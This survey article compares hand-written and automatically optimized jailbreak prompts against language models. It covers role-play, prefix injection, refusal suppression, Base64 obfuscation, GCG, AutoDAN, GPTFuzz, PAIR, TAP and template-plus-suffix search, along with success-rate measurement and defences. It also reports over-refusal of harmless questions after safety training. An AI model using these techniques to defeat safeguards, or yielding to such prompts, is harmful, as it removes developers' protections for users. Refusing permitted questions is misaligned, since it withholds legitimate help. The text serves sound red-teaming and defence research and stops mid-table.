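# Optimized and hand-written jailbreak prompts: which succeed most often, and why

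## What a jailbreak prompt is and how its success rate is counted

A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a large language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People write some of these prompts by hand, often as a story or a character for the model to play. Programs find others by trying many candidate texts, scoring each one and building on the best. Since 2023 researchers have published dozens of methods of both sorts, and they usually compare these methods by attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests in a test set for which an attack works. The comparison helps developers choose which attacks to run against a model before release.

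Automatic search usually beats a fixed hand-written template on a well-defended model. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the defences around it and how researchers score the answers. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, ranked optimized prompts first. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and found mixed results. On Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta that refused all 50 of their requests when asked plainly, a fixed science-fiction template succeeded on 15 requests, while the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), succeeded on 9. Those counts come from a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. A second judge, a trained classifier, counted 0 successes for the template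 and 2 for GCG. On another model, Vicuna, the first judge counted 32 successes for a search method called AutoDAN and 16 for the template. The counts are small, and the team does not claim that the differences are statistically significant, but they are enough to show that no single ranking holds everywhere.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pre-train a chat model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues almost any text, including harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, some of which are refusals of harmful requests. Many also add reinforcement learning, which makes responses that score well on human preferences more likely. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the refusals used in training into a stock refusal statement and a rationale. They found that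 the stock statement leads models to rely on surface cues, so a model can refuse a harmless question about where to shoot a good photo just as it would refuse one about shooting a person.

How much this training achieves depends on the method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used several methods to train the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests. They tested each version on 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some wrapped in well-known jailbreaks. The base model gave harmful answers to 65.5% of them, compared with 34.3% after training on example answers alone and 1.2% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training also made the model refuse more harmless questions that sound alarming. The base model refused 6.0% of these, while the two trained versions refused 59.6% and 34.4%, respectively. On 2,000 harder adversarial prompts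 from another collection, the best version still gave harmful answers to 21.8%.

One reason for this fragility is that refusal depends heavily on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 and found that it opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. When they forced the base version, which had no safety training, to start its answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also forced safety-trained models to start with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, and the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer.

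Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data and the reward. People don't naturally write example answers that start to comply and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the point where a harmful continuation would lower its reward. Their evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as changing almost nothing beyond the first few output tokens.

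A jailbreak prompt makes a model less likely to open with a refusal, and the model then uses its general abilities to write the rest of the answer. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines the attack as submitting a modified prompt *P′* to get an on-topic response to a prompt *P* that the model would refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that whoever decides whether the attack worked should compare the response with the original prompt *P*, because *P′* may look nothing like it. Attackers can also do without a jailbreak prompt by retraining the model or changing the settings that control how it picks words.

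### Four families of jailbreak prompt

As their running example, Wei and colleagues ask what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. This mild request can illustrate four common families of jailbreak prompts.

A *role-play prompt* asks the model to answer as a character or within a fiction. The attacker might describe a scene in a novel and ask one of the characters the question about the stop sign. The most famous example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which circulated online in early 2023 and gave ChatGPT an alternative persona.

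*Safety-objective subversion* makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. The attacker asks about the stop sign directly and adds a rule about the form of the answer. The rule seems harmless on its own, but no ordinary refusal can satisfy it. The name comes from Wei and colleagues' phrase "subtle subversion of the safety objective".

*Obfuscation* disguises the request by encoding, translating or rewording it. The attacker could send the stop-sign question in Zulu or in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. A capable model can still read it, but its safety training may have included few requests in that form.

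An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually by computation, so that a model errs on it. The idea is older than chatbots and comes largely from work on spam filters and image recognition. A few printed patches on a real stop sign, for example, can make a vision system classify it as a different sign. The best-known case for language models is the *adversarial suffix*, a computed string of tokens that is added after a question in plain English and looks mostly like gibberish to a reader. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG, a method for computing such strings, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG picks tokens that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

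Early writers distinguished this last family from jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues argued that a jailbreak draws out an ability the model has, whereas an adversarial example causes a mistake, and that people can usually read a jailbreak and reuse it across requests. Adversarial suffixes weaken this distinction. The mistake they cause is a failure to refuse, and Zou and colleagues built single suffixes to work on many different requests, so readability is the only difference that clearly remains.

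### What a prompt contains and how someone found it

The families overlap. DAN gives the model a character, but it also gives it many instructions and dictates how each answer must start, so it belongs to safety-objective subversion as much as to role-play. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists role-play as one way of exploiting a conflict between a model's objectives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has a class of "mixed attacks" for methods that combine techniques from several groups. Xu and colleagues instead put each method under its dominant mechanism, which keeps the list short but requires some judgement calls.

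A bigger source of confusion is that some of the usual labels, such as "role-play", describe what a prompt contains, while others, such as "optimized", describe how someone found it. An optimized prompt comes from an automatic search that scores candidates and keeps or improves the better ones. Both kinds of label can apply to the same prompt, so an adversarial suffix from GCG is both an adversarial example and an optimized prompt.

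A search can also produce a role-play prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, began with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films. In each round, a language model blended some pairs of descriptions and rewrote, lengthened or shortened others. The researchers measured how often the target model (the model under attack) refused harmful requests under each new persona, then kept the 35 personas with the fewest refusals. After 40 rounds, they had readable character descriptions that no person had written. Studies could classify these prompts as either role-play or optimized, depending on whether they sort prompts by content or by how they were made.

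| What the prompt contains | Written by a person | Found by automatic search |
|---|---|---|
| A character or story | DAN and similar prompts shared online | Personas from a genetic search |
| Rules that a refusal would break | An instruction on how the answer must open | A written template plus a suffix from random search |
| Disguised wording | A request in Base64 or Zulu | Small random changes to the text, retried until one works |
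| A computed string | Rarely practical by hand | An adversarial suffix from GCG |

Optimized and hand-written prompts overlap, because many searches start from a *seed*, a prompt that is often hand-written. In the overview by Chu and colleagues, AutoDAN and two other search methods start from jailbreak prompts that people wrote, because the space of possible texts is too large to search from nothing. GCG and PAIR do not use such a seed. In PAIR, one language model keeps revising a prompt while another scores the results. When a search that starts from a hand-written seed outperforms hand-written prompts, part of the credit belongs to the person who wrote the seed. The comparison then measures what the search adds to a hand-written prompt, and is weak evidence about whether machines write better prompts than people do.

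### Access and transfer

The methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. GCG needs *white-box access*, which means the attacker can see the model's internals, including its weights and the gradients that show how changing a token would alter the output. Hand-written prompts and PAIR work with *black-box access*, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST describes a range of cases in between. For instance, some services return token probabilities along with the text, and a search can use these to identify which failed prompts came close to working.

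Most companies do not publish their commercial chatbots' weights, so an attacker cannot run a white-box search on them. The attacker can instead run the search on an open model and try the resulting prompt on the closed one, which researchers call *transfer*. Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on small open models and sent them to the commercial systems of 2023. They reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% on Claude. They suspected that the GPT rates were high because one of their open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Because rates vary this much, a success rate for an optimized prompt means little unless it is reported with the model on which the search ran.

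### Successes, judges and baselines

The basic formula is a simple fraction. If a test set holds *m* forbidden requests and the attack succeeds on *n* of them, then

ASR = *n* / *m*.

Researchers normally calculate the attack success rate as a share of requests, although the name suggests a share of attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attacker who needs fifty tries to get one answer may therefore score the same as an attacker who needs one. Some studies count other units. For example, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) divides the number of jailbroken conversations by the total number of conversations.

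A *judge*, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, determines whether a response counts as a success. Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 count a response as a success only if it did more than rephrase or translate the question, gave the attacker the information sought, and contained some of the content requested. GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators on about 95% of a sample of 640 responses, but judges' errors can favour one kind of attack over another.

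The evolved personas show why the judge's criterion matters. On one standard set of harmful requests, they cut GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from nearly 99% to about 1%, so a judge that checked only for refusals would have counted almost every attempt as a success. But the share of responses that Zhang and colleagues counted as harmful hardly changed, because the model mostly stopped refusing while still withholding the harmful content.

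Even with a good judge, a success rate needs to be compared with a *baseline*, the success rate when researchers make the forbidden requests without a jailbreak. Qi and colleagues call this baseline the "harmfulness rate" and use ASR only for responses under attack.

A jailbreak's success rate can include requests that the model would have answered anyway. Suppose a jailbreak scores 0.62 on a set of 160 requests, which means about 99 successes. If the model refuses all 160 when asked plainly, the jailbreak accounts for all 99. Chu and colleagues used a set of this size, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that its baselines, the share of requests answered when asked plainly, ran from 0.31 on Llama 2 to 0.52 on Vicuna. With a baseline of 0.31, the model already answers about 50 requests and refuses 110, so the same score of 0.62 means that the jailbreak adds 49 successes, or 45% of the refused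 requests. With a baseline of 0.52, the model already answers 83 and refuses 77, so the jailbreak adds only 16, or 21%.

The calculation assumes that the jailbreak never stops the model from answering a request it would have answered anyway, which is not always true. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, several published attacks on GPT-4o-mini scored slightly below the plain requests. Baselines as high as 0.52 also partly reflect the choice of questions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 questions, such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, are not forbidden under any reasonable reading of a usage policy.

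Subtracting the baseline can reverse a comparison. In the tests by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, GCG scored 34% on Vicuna and 18% on Llama 2 under the judge that checked for specific and convincing answers. Vicuna gave successful answers to 24% of the plain requests and Llama 2 to none, so GCG added 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 18 on Llama 2.

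## Hand-written prompts: role-play, conflicting instructions and disguise

Users of early chatbots found jailbreaks by trial and error and passed them around online. In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons these prompts worked, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and wrote new prompts to test each one.

### Competing objectives

Training rewards a chat model for continuing text plausibly, doing what the user asks and refusing harmful requests. When these goals conflict, they are called competing objectives. An attacker can exploit the conflict with a prompt that the model can refuse only by doing badly at the first two goals.

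The simplest example is *prefix injection*, which tells the model to open its answer with a set eager phrase. The model tends to obey because training penalizes it for refusing harmless instructions like this one. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in the pre-training text, so the model then tends to carry on with the answer. Qi and colleagues later measured this dependence on the first few tokens directly. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a bare greeting to test whether its wording mattered, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 22% to 6%, compared with 3% for the plain requests.

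*Refusal suppression* gives the model rules against apologies, disclaimers and words typical of refusals. It succeeded on 25% of requests with GPT-4, and on none when the team reversed the rules to invite apologies. *Style injection* works less directly, for instance by banning long words, which makes it hard for the model to write the formal sentences it normally uses to refuse.

These are all forms of safety-objective subversion. Role-play mostly belongs with them, since templates such as DAN also rely on prefix injection. But a story can also work without any rule that conflicts with refusing. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) suggests that models may act as if their policies don't apply in a fictional world. If so, the weakness is a gap in what safety training covered, and fiction resembles disguise as much as it resembles conflicting instructions.

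### Mismatched generalization

Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow instructions in forms that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization, and it is the usual explanation for why obfuscation works. Their examples include Morse code, swapped synonyms, sensitive words split into pieces, and translation.

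The Base64 attack encodes the request and asks for an encoded answer. It succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of the time. Encoding only the request lowered the rates to 9% and 0%, and encoding only the answer lowered them to 6% and 3%. Hiding the question therefore explains only part of the effect. An encoded answer also keeps the model from starting its reply in the usual way, much as prefix injection does, so both explanations apply even to this standard example of disguise.

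Disguise also works only if the model can decode it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models in the study, gave unclear responses to 91% of the Base64 prompts and harmful answers to 3%. Claude v1.3 had similar trouble with a simple letter-substitution cipher. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves, since safety training would have to cover each new ability. They thought scale would not remove competing objectives either, because methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are designed to keep the model close to its pre-trained version while teaching it to refuse.

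Some prompts are hard to place under either heading. Wei and colleagues list requests for answers in JSON, a data format, as a case of mismatched generalization, but they also test a JSON rule as a kind of style injection. The attack in *Adversarial Tales* puts harmful content into a short cyberpunk story and asks the model to analyse the story's structure using the folklorist Vladimir Propp's method. The prompt combines fiction, an unusual style and a formal task.

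### The experiment of 2023

In late April and early May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompt types, including the plain request, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main test set had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's records of people attacking its models, so the developers had already used examples like these to improve safety.

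The researchers labelled every response by hand. "Good Bot" meant a refusal, "Bad Bot" meant a harmful answer on the topic of the original request, and "Unclear" covered everything else, such as a reply about bath bombs to a question about bombs. They did not grade the accuracy or detail of the harmful answers. The table gives the share labelled "Bad Bot".

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
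|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| All three combined | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| The three plus style rules | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| The same plus website content and format rules | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Combining techniques worked on some requests where each technique failed alone. On Claude v1.3, prefix injection succeeded on 0 requests, refusal suppression on 5 and Base64 on 12, so separately they succeeded on at most 17 different requests. The three together succeeded on 21, including at least four on which none of them had worked alone.

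The best kind of prompt also differed between models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not read Base64, the combinations failed and two role-play templates from a sharing website reached 97% success. On Claude v1.3, role-play almost never worked. The study's text reports a success rate of zero, but its detailed results show 9% for one template that adds a scripted rant to the role-play. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Under two of the four role-play templates, Claude even failed a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn".

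The 100% in the last row is the success rate for an attacker who can try 28 prompts on each request and needs only one to work. Having many prompts raises this rate even when each one is weak. If 28 independent attacks each had a 10% chance of success, at least one would work 1 − 0.9²⁸, or about 95%, of the time. Real attacks tend to succeed on the same requests, and here the strongest single prompts were already close to the maximum. Compared with those prompts, choosing among all 28 added two successful requests on GPT-4 and five on Claude v1.3.

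But the researchers picked the strongest prompt by comparing all of them on the same 32 requests, which might have overstated its success rate. To check for this, they used a second set of 317 requests that they did not look at until they had collected the data. GPT-4 wrote these requests, and the team removed near-duplicates and any that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 answered when asked plainly. On this set, the winning combinations scored 93% on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude v1.3, so luck in the selection explains little of their success. Even so, trying many hand-written prompts and keeping the best is a small search.

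### The prompts people share

Researchers designed most of the prompts in that experiment. To see what ordinary users were writing, Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts for *Do Anything Now* (2023) from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites, between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, largely from the tags users had given them. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

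The team grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and found 131 clusters, most of them tiny. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They asked each of six models each question five times, and counted a response as a success only if it answered the question instead of refusing or merely describing the subject.

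The average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 68.5%, compared with a baseline of 41.0%. The baseline was high because the model answered many of the questions, such as those on political lobbying, without a jailbreak. On illegal activity, where it usually refused, the jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%. They lowered the rate on lobbying from 96.7% to 89.6%, partly because some templates gave the model a persona unrelated to the question. The average template added less than three percentage points on Google's PaLM 2.

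Success rates vary widely between prompts. Using the best prompt for each topic gave a success rate of 99.8% on GPT-3.5, and 15 of the 55 prompts exceeded 95%. Comparing a search method with the average online template is therefore a much easier test than comparing it with the best one. Popularity is also a poor guide to effectiveness. Shen and colleagues tested another 129 prompts from smaller clusters, and 16 of them exceeded 95%.

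Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days. So for most of 2023, jailbreaks did not quickly stop working after being posted publicly.

### Why a fixed template ages

That changed with the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023. The average success rate of the 55 prompts had been 68.5% on the March version and 67.1% on the June version, but it fell to 10.3% on the November version. The baseline success rate, for questions asked without a jailbreak prompt, hardly changed and ended at 41.6%, so the average jailbreak prompt now did much worse than asking directly.

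The model still refused when the researchers put trivial arithmetic into the failed templates, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the template. Introducing typing errors into 10% of the words of the most effective prompts raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Attackers typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a template's original score. The safeguard apparently detected the wording of known jailbreaks better than the techniques they used.

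Fixed templates are easy to learn in this way because the same long text is reused with different questions. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) notes that such prompts fall close together when researchers represent their meaning as numbers. Even simple word matching can pick out many of them. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of online prompts for a few stock phrases and found 318 candidates, of which 223 were, on inspection, reusable jailbreaks.

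Defenders can exploit this without retraining the chat model, which is slow and expensive. Piet and colleagues trained a small, separate detector on one month of prompts from 2023 and tested it on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so attackers' prompts did change, but slowly. A detector retrained each week on its own labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while flagging only 0.1% of harmless prompts. But Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not tailor their prompts to the detector, and the rewording results suggest that tailoring can take little effort.

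Whether old jailbreak templates keep working also depends on whether a developer has trained against them. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open models. The best averaged a 73% success rate, compared with 44% for the plain requests, and AIM, a role-play template from 2023, was still in the top three. But the best prompt succeeded only 6% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. An algorithm that learned from feedback which of the 70 to send raised the rate on that model to 49%, so some old prompts still worked there, though not the famous ones.

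Attackers who face newer defences seem to favour disguise. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers. The selection was deliberate, so the count does not measure how common or successful ciphers are, but it shows that skilled attackers still use the idea behind the Base64 attack.

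### What a persona changes

Role-play may keep working even as individual templates stop working. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question on three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The models gave harmful responses to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. The researchers put the persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service's operator normally controls, so a chatbot's users may not be able to do the same.

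Milder framing can also reduce refusals. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to produce rhetorical fallacies. When the prompt presented the task as coaching, no model refused more than 0.6% of the time. Refusals depended less on which of the 80 claims was under debate, with average rates across all framings ranging from 19.3% to 30.3%. The fallacies do little harm, and under the coaching frame the models nearly always labelled them as fallacies, so the result is better evidence about refusals than about dangerous content.

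Personas can make a model more cautious, too. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on a standard set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona at first answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. Over a long conversation, their handling of harmful requests drifted back towards that of the models without one. A persona's effect therefore depends on the character described and on how long the model stays in it. Automated searches over persona descriptions, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, exploit the differences between characters.

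Researchers study what happens inside a model by recording its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. They look for a *direction*, a pattern in those numbers that separates two kinds of input, such as harmful and harmless requests. They then add or remove the pattern to test whether it affects the model's behaviour.

*HARC* (2026) measured one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. While the model processed a DAN prompt, the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal stayed intact. Under CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, both signals were weak and the prompt resembled a harmless one. These results roughly match what the two explanations from 2023 would predict, which is that a model given conflicting instructions recognizes the danger but fails to act on it, while disguise prevents the model from recognizing it. The search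 method PAIR fits less well, because its prompts lowered the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal.

Other work supports this account of role-play. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) varied the persona, scenario and closing instructions separately and found that each one's effect depends on context. According to the literature review in *SpecCloak* (2026), Chowdhury and colleagues showed that role-play weakens the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

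Lu and colleagues looked at the persona itself. They averaged a model's activations while it played each of 275 roles, then took the difference between its default assistant character and the average role. The resulting "Assistant Axis" measures how far a model has moved from its usual character. If *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* the axis and *τ* a chosen minimum, their defence replaces *h* with

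*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how assistant-like the activation is. Nothing changes while this value is above *τ*. When it falls below, the formula lifts it back to the minimum. On the two models where the team tested this defence, it cut harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Distance from the assistant is only part of the story, though. The roles of angel and demon lay about equally far from it, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

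Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, traced where a persona interferes with refusal. When they added a "compliant persona" direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing that direction at a late layer brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Strengthening the refusal signal at an early layer did not help, but strengthening it at two late layers brought the rate back up to 65.5%. The model still seems to compute a refusal, which the persona then blocks before it reaches the output.

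Refusals fell by more than successful attacks rose. After the change, Zhong and Li classed 42.2% of the responses as real compliance and 56.2% as incoherent or only partly harmful. They altered the activations directly, in two fairly small models, so a written persona may have a weaker effect or act in a slightly different place in the model.

The idea of a single refusal direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) worked with 11 such directions and found that they produce different kinds of refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which mainly studies models that do not use the standard transformer design, strengthening refusal alone still let 38.0% of role-play attacks succeed. Also suppressing the persona reduced that to 17.5%.

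Some defences now target the persona effect as a whole. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) describes training meant to stop the persona in a prompt from affecting whether the model refuses, and *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a safety-minded role into the model's weights. If such training works against unfamiliar personas, attackers will no longer be able to revive an old role-play template just by rewording it.

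## Optimized prompts: how the search works and why it should win

Attackers can often get a failed template to work again by rewording it, but someone has to think of each new wording and try it. An automatic search does this instead. In each round, it proposes changed versions of a prompt, scores them and builds the next round from the best. It stops when a prompt works or when it has used a set number of attempts.

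Search methods differ mainly in how they propose changes to a prompt and how they score the result. Some measure how likely the prompt makes a chosen answer, which requires the model's output probabilities. Others have a judge rate the model's answer, so they need only the text any chatbot user sees.

### Gradient-guided suffixes

To search for a GCG suffix, Zou and colleagues needed a score they could compute without knowing the harmful answer in advance, since most requests have many possible answers. They chose the probability that the model begins by agreeing and restating the request, the same kind of opening used in prefix injection. Targeting only the first word would be riskier, because a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless could also make an agreeable first word more likely.

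Let *x* be the request plus the suffix, and let *y*₁, …, *y*ₕ be the tokens of the chosen opening. GCG tries to minimize the loss

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₕ | *x*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁).

The probability of the whole opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. If an opening has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.4 and the loss is 0.92. A suffix that raises both probabilities to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.21.

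Lowering this loss is hard because text is made of discrete tokens. An attacker can make one pixel of an image slightly brighter, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a small change well. But an attacker can't change a token slightly, only replace it with another. The gradient describes a tiny step towards the new token, so its prediction for the full replacement can be badly wrong.

Testing every swap would take too long, though. A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 640,000 single-token swaps. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It samples swaps from the shortlist at random, runs the model on each and makes the swap with the lowest actual loss. Then it repeats the process with new gradients.

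Zou and colleagues compared GCG with older methods on a strict test, in which Vicuna had to output each of 100 harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded on 88% of them. AutoPrompt, which works almost the same way but picks one position before each swap, succeeded on 25%. PEZ and GBDA, two methods that rely more heavily on gradients, succeeded on none.

GCG needs a lot of computation as well as white-box access. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) ran GCG for comparison, with a budget of about 256,000 queries per request.

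### Evolving hand-written prompts

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same loss as GCG but needs no gradients. It runs a genetic algorithm on variations of a DAN prompt written by a language model. In each round, the best-scoring prompts survive unchanged. The algorithm fills the other places by drawing prompts at random, favoring high scores, then swapping sentences between them and rewording some. It also scores individual words based on the scores of the prompts they appear in, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with the high-scoring words.

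The search starts from a known prompt, so the success rates before and after show how much the search added. Any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The original prompt succeeded on 2.3% of requests on Llama 2 and 34.2% on Vicuna. After the search, the rates were 60.8% and 97.7%. The comparison favours the search because it produced a separate prompt for each request, while the original prompt was the same for all.

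The seed also helped. A basic version of the algorithm reached 27.3% on Llama 2 when it started from a bland instruction to answer every query, and 41.5% when it started from DAN, even though DAN almost never worked on Llama 2 by itself. Better rewording and the search over words accounted for the rest of the full version's success rate.

GPTFuzz also changes hand-written templates, but it scores them by whether they work. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) adapted fuzzing, which finds software bugs by feeding a program many altered inputs. They started with a pool of 77 templates from the internet. A language model rephrases, lengthens, shortens or merges these templates, or writes new ones in a similar style. A small classifier then judges the target's answers, and a new template joins the pool if it succeeds on at least one request.

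The method also has to decide which template to change next. Its rule builds on a standard formula that gives each template the value

*r̄* + *c*√(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *r̄* is the template's average reward so far, *n* is how often the search has chosen it, *N* is the total number of rounds and *c* is a constant. The first term favours templates that have done well, and the second favours those that the search has neglected.

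How much GPTFuzz could improve on human templates depended on the target model. The best human template already succeeded on 99 of 100 requests on both Vicuna and ChatGPT, leaving almost no room for improvement. On Llama 2, the best human template succeeded on 20, and a search with 50,000 queries found one that succeeded on 60. When Yu and colleagues started only from templates that had failed on every request, the search still found one that succeeded on 53% of the requests.

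Feedback seems to matter more than rewording. Yu and colleagues also tested Masterkey, which has a language model rewrite the best human template without learning from the results, and it did about as well as the human templates. But GPTFuzz's new templates tend to share the structure and phrasing of the old ones and seldom contain a new idea.

### Letting another model revise the prompt

PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced, uses an attacking model to write and revise prompts. The target answers each prompt, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. If it failed, the attacking model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, explains what to improve and tries again. The target has no memory of earlier prompts.

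PAIR has no seed prompt, but people still supply some of the ideas. They give the attacking model one of three sets of written instructions, with examples, for using logical argument, appeals to authority or role-play. As a result, many of the prompts it writes use role-play.

Chao and colleagues ran PAIR in many short conversations side by side, with at most 90 queries per request. It succeeded on 88% of requests on Vicuna, 48% on GPT-4, 4% on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2. Its successes on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average. Ten leading hand-written templates averaged 56% on Vicuna, the same as GCG in that test, but only 3% on GPT-4.

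*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. Its method, TAP, generates several revisions of each prompt and discards any that no longer match the original request. It sends the rest to the target, scores the answers and keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 44% with 47.1. Limiting TAP to one revision at a time cut its rate to 48%. Removing its check for off-topic prompts cut the rate from 84% to 72% and more than doubled the number of queries. Mehrotra and colleagues think that off-topic prompts can take all the places in the next round, leaving none for useful ones.

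TAP succeeded on 4% of requests on Llama 2, and PAIR on 0%. Mehrotra and colleagues compared these results with a 54% success rate for GCG, which they took from an earlier test. Chao and colleagues later measured 2% for GCG on Llama 2, using different requests and a different judge, so it is unclear how large an advantage gradients give on that model.

### A template plus random search

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) combines a long hand-written template with a computed suffix, a method that later comparisons call LAA. The template consists mostly of rules about the form of the answer, so it is a case of safety-objective subversion. At each step, the search changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at random and keeps the change only if it makes an agreeing first word of the reply more likely.

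This needs no gradients, only the probability of one output token, which OpenAI's service returned at the time. For difficult requests, the search starts from a suffix that worked on an easier request. Starting this way raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 50% to 100%.

The researchers tested 50 requests and counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the top score. The table shows the results for the template alone and for the template with search, including reuse of suffixes from easier requests.

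| Target model | Template alone | Template with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 8% | 12% |

Even the template, though written by a person, is partly a product of search. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose its rules one at a time by measuring how much each one raised the probability that GPT-3.5 Turbo would begin its reply with an agreeing word.

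The methods need very different kinds of access. Their costs are harder to compare, because the studies report them in different units.

| Method | What the score measures | Access needed | Reported cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Probability of an agreeing opening | Weights and gradients | About 256,000 queries |
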